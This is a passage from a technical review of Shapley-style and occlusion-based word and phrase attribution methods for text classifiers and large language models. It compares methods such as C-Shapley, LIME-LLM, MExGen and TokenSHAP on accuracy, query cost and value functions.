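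score(p) = the average, over sampled surroundings, of [output with p − output with p padded]

In the experiments, the program varied ten words near the phrase and left more distant words unchanged. It drew 20 samples, which takes 40 classifier runs per word or phrase.

This is almost the reverse of C-Shapley, which keeps the actual neighbors and drops everything farther away. It also differs from running the classifier on a bare span, which Jin and colleagues tested as a baseline. The table gives the correlations they found between word scores and the weights of a simple linear model, and between phrase scores and people's ratings of the same phrases.

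| Scores compared | Classifier | Bare span | Sampling and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 phrases | BERT | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| SST-2 phrases | LSTM | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 words | BERT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 words | LSTM | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Yelp words | BERT | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Yelp words | LSTM | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TACRED words | BERT | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| TACRED words | LSTM | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Yelp contains business reviews, and TACRED contains sentences labeled with how two people or organizations in them are related. Bare spans worked fairly well for the LSTMs but poorly for BERT, especially when the span was a single word. C-Shapley relies heavily on single words and short spans, so it may have the same problem, though some of the error may cancel because it subtracts one short text's score from another's. In a separate test on BERT, filling in the surrounding words also worked much better than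 replacing them with padding.

The comparison favors sampling and occlusion in one respect, because a linear model gives each word the same weight in every sentence, and averaging over a word's surroundings also produces a general score. A general score can be a disadvantage when explaining a particular sentence. Suppose "not" raises the log odds of "negative" by 3 before a positive word and lowers them by 3 before a negative one. If the language model supplies positive and negative words equally often, "not" scores zero, and the method has to score the whole phrase "not heartwarming" to capture the effect. Jin and colleagues intend this, because they want to show how words combine into phrases, but it doesn't help someone who needs one score per word.

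The method can detect a word's interaction with a distant word if the distant word is outside the resampled span. When the program resamples five words on each side of "Tuesday" in the delivery note, "Monday" stays in place and "Tuesday" scores close to 1. If the two days were closer together, the program would usually replace "Monday" and miss the interaction.

Jin and colleagues found that varying more of the surrounding words improved the correlations at first but soon stopped helping. They take this as a sign that distant words rarely interact, and note that C-Shapley makes a similar assumption. However, correlations with a linear model can't show whether words interact, so this is weak evidence for the assumption.

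Kim and colleagues object that the method still replaces the phrase with a blank token, so half of its queries contain a gap. In a long review, the distant words may also determine the label by themselves, so removing "sucks" would change little. Jin and colleagues suggest addressing this by using Shapley values within their method, which would require many more runs.

### Replacement text from large language models

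Later methods use stronger language models to write the replacements. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares its method with ReAGent, which fills gaps with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. When the gaps are large, the paper replaces RoBERTa with a model that handles longer texts. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences in a model's written reasoning.

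Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps for LIME. The program chooses which words to keep, and the language model must copy these exactly and replace the others. It is instructed to write replacements that preserve the classifier's original label in half of the 20 versions of each text, and that push the classifier toward a different label in the other half. The program then runs the classifier on all 20 versions and fits a linear model to its outputs.

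Mihaila and colleagues also encountered the problem of restored meaning. A language model asked to replace "terrible" may produce "poor", which leaves the sentiment unchanged. When the goal is a different label, they therefore instruct the model not to replace important words with synonyms.

They tested the method on 150 texts by checking whether the words that people had marked came above the others in its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

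| Method | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internals | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe, which lets a language model paraphrase freely | 0.439 | 0.391 |

LLiMe did worse than a random ranking on both data sets. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to free paraphrasing, which changes many parts of a sentence at once and makes it hard to isolate the effect of one word.

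The test measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier, and the method's design may favor such agreement. To get a version with a different label, the program tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and tells the language model to change the label. The linear model will then tend to give those words high scores. If a classifier relied on a word that seems unimportant, like "Posting", the method might rarely test it. Twenty versions are also very few for a 20-word sentence, because the linear model has to estimate about as many scores as it has observations.

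*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) combines replacements with Shapley-style sampling. Its method, ConceptX, scores only the content words of a prompt and leaves words like "the" in place. When a content word is outside the coalition, ConceptX deletes it or replaces it with an antonym or a neutral alternative written by GPT-4o mini. The value function measures how similar the model's new response is to the original response or to another target text.

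On prompts of fewer than 60 tokens, ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, a Shapley-style method that deletes words. But unlike TokenSHAP, ConceptX scores only content words, so this result doesn't show that replacing words caused the improvement. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that "neutral" is ambiguous, which is why they added antonyms. An antonym is easier to define, but replacing "heartwarming" with "depressing" measures the difference between two opposite claims, so a word could get a high score mainly because its antonym has a strong effect.

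### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with C-Shapley and gives the number of classifier runs each one requires for the nine-word movie review. These counts exclude the language model's computation.

| Method | What the classifier receives | Runs for nine words | Interactions it can capture | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Shapley, k = 2 | Short spans, some with the target word missing | 60 | Among words up to two positions from the target | Misses distant words that act together |
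| Input marginalization | The full text with one word replaced | About 7,100, or 90 with ten replacements per word | Between the target and all other words, but only in the full text | Gives predictable words low scores |
| Conditional Shapley values, generative model | Complete, realistic texts | Up to 512 times the number of fillings | All, in every coalition | Credits words that the model ignores |
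| Conditional Shapley values, substitute model | Complete training texts; the substitute receives masked ones | 512 runs of the substitute, after training it | All, in every coalition | Credits words that the model ignores |
| Sampling and occlusion | Texts with new words around the target, with and without the target | 360 | Between the target and distant words; averages over nearby ones | Loses the effect of the actual neighbors |
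| LIME-LLM | Fluent texts with several words replaced | 20 | None separately; a linear fit averages over them | Reflects the language model's choice of replacements |

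## Can connected spans explain today's large language models?

Most large language models generate text instead of predicting a class, so C-Shapley needs a new value function before it can explain them. It must also handle prompts much longer than a movie review. No published study seems to have tested C-Shapley on a generative model from 2025 or 2026, but tests of related methods suggest roughly how well it would work.

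### Turning an answer into a number

One option is to keep the model's original answer and measure how likely the model is to write it when it receives only part of the prompt. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log probability over the answer's ℓ tokens:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) × the sum, over the answer's tokens, of log P(token | the words in S and the answer's earlier tokens)

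When the answer is one token, this is the value function that Chen and colleagues used for classifiers. The program feeds the model the original answer and reads off the probabilities, so the model generates no new text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this with eight small models.

Feeding in the answer's earlier words can hide the prompt's influence on the later ones. Suppose a passage in the prompt leads a model to answer "Wilhelm Röntgen". Without the passage, the probability of "Wilhelm" falls from 90% to 10%, but the probability of "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm" falls only from 99% to 95%. The log probabilities drop by 2.20 and 0.04, an average of 1.12, and nearly all of the drop comes from "Wilhelm". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret such scores without knowing how the method treats the answer's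 earlier words.

This value function also needs the model's probabilities. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude don't provide them, and some other closed models list only the most likely tokens. Such a list is of little use to C-Shapley, which may give the model only a four-word span. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that heavily reducing a prompt can make the original answer too improbable to appear on the list. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) gets its probabilities from an open model instead, but the scores then partly describe the open model rather than the closed one.

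The alternative is to let the model write a new answer to each reduced prompt and compare it with the original. Several methods do this:

| Value function | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the original answer | Support for its exact wording | Needs the model's probabilities |
| Word overlap, with rare words counting more | Whether the new answer uses the same words | "It is safe" and "It is not safe" look similar |
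| Similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of text) | Whether the answers are about the same thing | Can miss a small but decisive difference |
| Entailment | Whether the new answer follows from the original | Depends on a second model's judgment |
| Share of answers that meet a rule, such as containing "no" | Support for one chosen conclusion | Needs several answers per query |

Whether the scores use log probabilities or the text alone has a large effect on the rankings. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored parts of news articles that a small model had summarized, the two kinds of rankings had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58. The researchers recommend log probabilities where available, because those scores held up best when the test used a different value function.

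Sampled answers add noise. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) requests ten answers per query and counts how many meet a rule. If the true share is one half, this estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 22 points. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the right total if the program draws a new answer each time it needs the same coalition. Storing and reusing the first answer restores the total but doesn't make that answer more representative.

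This noise would probably affect short spans most. A model that receives only "not heartwarming or" may reply with a request for clarification, and it may do the same for "heartwarming or". Both replies would be about equally unlike the original answer, so much of the difference between them would be due to chance.

### The cost of a 2,000-word prompt

A 2,000-word prompt has 2,000 + 1,999 + 1,998 + 1,997 = 7,994 spans of up to four words. The table compares this with other ways of scoring every word. The last row covers methods that remove only words within a three-word window.

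| Method | Queries | Share of the prompt in each query |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2,001 | At least 99.95% |
| Regression on spans of up to four words | 7,994 | At most 0.2% |
| C-Shapley, k = 2 | About 18,000 | At most 0.25% |
| L-Shapley, k = 2 | About 32,000 | At most 0.25% |
| Removing words within a three-word window | 7,996 | At least 99.85% |

The number of queries is a misleading measure of computation here. If the program deletes the missing words, the model processes only about 20,000 words in total for the 7,994 spans, compared with about four million for leave-one-out. Spans may therefore require less computation, at least if the answers are short and the program doesn't reuse computation between queries.

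A bigger problem is that spans leave out parts of the prompt that the model needs. If the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, a four-word span from the article contains no task, and a span from the instruction contains the task without the text to summarize.

The obvious remedy is to include the instruction in every query and take spans only from the article. With a 50-word instruction and a 1,950-word article, this takes 7,794 queries totaling about 410,000 words, still roughly a tenth of the words leave-one-out requires. The instruction no longer gets a score, and the "empty" prompt contains only the instruction. The scores therefore measure what the article adds, which may be very little if the model could answer without it. "Summarize this article" followed by four words is also a strange request, even though those words are contiguous.

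Larger units help more. If the article has about 100 sentences, it has 394 spans of up to four sentences, and each span can contain about 80 words. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether a restaurant suited a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer didn't want to eat raw meat. The words "tartare" and "raw" are 38 positions apart, so word-level C-Shapley would need k = 38 and up to 1,521 queries per word to include both. The sentences that contain them are only three apart. The text has seven sentences, so computing the exact Shapley values of all of them takes only 128 queries in total.

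### What current tools send to the model

Most tools for explaining language models already use larger units, but they don't require the remaining units to be contiguous. The table lists five of these tools: TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), TextGenSHAP (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024), TokenShapley (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) and CafGa (Boyle and colleagues).

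| Tool | Units | Subsets it queries |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or longer strings | The prompt without each unit in turn, plus random subsets |
| TextGenSHAP | Passages, then sentences, then words | Units added in random order, with padding for the rest |
| MExGen | Sentences, then phrases or words | The prompt without a few units |
| TokenShapley | Tokens | Subsets of stored tokens, which never go to the language model |
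| CafGa | Segments that the user marks | Random subsets, as in KernelSHAP |

TokenSHAP is less close to the Shapley value than its name suggests. It subtracts the average similarity of the answers without a word from the average similarity of the answers with it. Averaged over all subsets, this gives roughly the Banzhaf value instead. If the program uses only the prompts with one word missing, the ranking is the same as for leave-one-out. The printed algorithm in fact never gets beyond those prompts, because it limits the total number of subsets to the number of words. (The limit was probably meant to be a minimum.)

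Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so their 0.017 gap is error in the test, and TokenSHAP's lead of 0.016 over them is about the same size.

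TextGenSHAP's main contribution was speed. It scores passages first and looks inside only those that score above a threshold. It also reuses earlier answers as guesses for new ones, because the model can check a guess faster than it can write an answer. For ten documents and the model T5-XXL, this cut the time from 20.3 hours to as little as 1.1 hours. Enouen and colleagues then used the scores to reorder search results and measured how many relevant passages came near the top. This measure rose from 84.2 to 88.5 on one set of questions but fell from 80.2 to 77.3 on another. They attribute the drop to incomplete relevance labels. The test measures how useful the scores are for search rather than how faithful they are to the model.

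TokenShapley avoids strange prompts. It stores a numerical representation of the text before each token in the source documents. For each token of the answer, it finds the stored entries with the most similar preceding text and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The Shapley values measure how much each entry contributes to this vote. With Llama 3, its choice matched the passage marked by annotators in 92.5% of cases on one data set and 82.2% on another, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for a simpler similarity method.

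However, a source token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. The method can find where a model may have copied a date, but it could credit a "not" in the source only for a "not" in the answer. Xiao and colleagues also removed the top-scored sentences from news articles and measured how much less likely the original summary became. With Llama 3, the summary's log probability fell by 1.01 using TokenShapley's scores and by 1.38 using those of ContextCite, which fits a linear model to 64 reduced prompts. This test favors ContextCite's design, but the result suggests that running the actual model on reduced prompts is still useful.

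In the test of CafGa, ten people marked their own segments, and four specialists then compared the resulting explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. PartitionSHAP, which is part of the SHAP software library, gives all the tokens in a span the same score. The specialists found the explanations based on human segments most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The sample was small, and people may prefer segments that match their own reading. In the restaurant example, though, splitting the important sentences into phrases also raised the score on a deletion test from 0.77 to 0.96.

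Removing whole sentences leaves the text less broken, but it still has gaps. Keeping a random half of 100 sentences leaves about 25 separate pieces, averaging two sentences each. Every piece is readable, but it may depend on a sentence that was removed. In the restaurant description, one sentence introduces the chef and the next mentions "her first trip to France", so removing the first leaves it unclear who "her" refers to.

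### The closest tests of a contiguity limit

MExGen includes a version of L-Shapley, which makes it the nearest thing to a test of Chen and colleagues' ideas on recent models. But it reverses the original method. L-Shapley removes everything outside the neighborhood, whereas MExGen keeps everything outside it and removes only units inside. For the larger models, the neighborhood is the target and one unit on each side. The target's score is its Shapley value among these three, with the rest of the prompt in place. (As printed, the formula gives the first and last units only two thirds of their proper weight, an edge error much like C-Shapley's.)

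Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scored units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured the area under the curve of the falling value function. Higher is better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable. C-LIME, their version of LIME, removes at most two or three units at a time. The last column shows the results when the model itself ranked the units by importance.

| Model and task | C-LIME | Local Shapley | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP | Model's own ranking |
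|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, XSUM summaries | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM summaries | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | – | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 | – | 13.5 |

Local Shapley values barely improved on leave-one-out, but the experiment makes the methods look more alike than they are. For these models, all three MExGen methods used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split further. The test also removes units from an otherwise complete prompt, as leave-one-out does, so it can't show how a method that keeps only short spans would perform.

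Naudot and colleagues use a similar sliding-window method. It calculates Shapley values within a window of consecutive units, keeps all the text outside the window, and averages over the windows that contain the target. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the exact Shapley value. They prove that window lengths in between can violate both efficiency and symmetry.

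*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) limits its queries to contiguous text, for much the same reason as C-Shapley. The method trains language models to write text for product searches. To find out which phrases deserve credit, it sends runs of consecutive phrases to a search system and measures the quality of the results. Nath and colleagues argue that skipping phrases would produce fragmented queries and confuse the measurement. The method adds a phrase only at the beginning or end of a run, so it also avoids the gap that the target word leaves in C-Shapley.

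The method takes an unweighted average of the contributions, so it can give equally necessary phrases different scores. If a search succeeds only when all three of its phrases are present, the outer phrases score 1/3 each and the middle one scores 0. In training, the method reached a given search quality in about 400 steps, compared with over 800 for a method that gives every token the same credit. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contiguity. The spans also go to a search system, for which a short phrase is a normal input, rather than to a generative model.

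### Using spans in practice

Anyone who wants to try C-Shapley on a language model should probably start with sentences as units, a fixed instruction and the corrected weights. With 100 sentences and k = 2, this takes 879 queries. The program can then split the highest-scored sentences into phrases, as MExGen does, though Boyle and colleagues point out that this approach can miss an important phrase in a sentence that first scored low. If there are only about ten units, it is better to calculate the exact Shapley value, which takes 1,024 queries for ten units and doesn't require choosing k.

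For longer texts, one can reasonably choose k by raising it until the ranking stops changing or the queries become too expensive. A stable ranking doesn't prove that k is large enough. In the delivery note about "Tuesday" and "Monday", for example, the scores don't change until k = 6.

Leave-one-out is a useful check because it makes the opposite mistake. *TracLLM* (2025) analyzes two cases in long prompts, one where the answer requires several texts together and one where any one of them is enough. The table shows the scores for two units that are far apart, where v is 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 otherwise.

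| Situation | Exact Shapley value | C-Shapley, small k | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both units | 1/2 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| Either unit is enough | 1/2 each | 1 each | 0 each |

A unit may score high only with leave-one-out because it depends on distant text. If it scores high only with C-Shapley, it may repeat information found elsewhere, or the model may be overconfident about fragments. Leave-one-out takes just 101 queries for 100 sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how to approximate all of its scores with fewer queries.

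To test for distant interactions directly, take the ten or so highest-scored units from both methods and calculate this for every pair g and h:

v(full prompt) − v(without g) − v(without h) + v(without both)

The result is 1 if the answer needs both units, −1 if either is enough, and 0 if their effects add. Ten units have 45 pairs, so testing every pair takes only 45 queries beyond those for leave-one-out. Testing pairs can miss larger groups. For example, if three sentences state the same fact, every pair scores 0. Methods such as SPEX can find such groups but need many more queries.

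Finally, the calculation is worth repeating with a second way of removing text. If the model's weights are public, the program can hide units through the attention mask and leave the prompt's structural tokens visible, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does for models that process images and text. If the model is closed, the program can replace phrases with neutral ones. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) does this for a financial news classifier, replacing "earnings" with "financial statement". A second method won't necessarily give better scores, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from filling gaps with words from BERT instead of deleting text. But if a sentence ranks near the top with one method and near the bottom with the other, its score depends more on how the program removed text than on the sentence itself.
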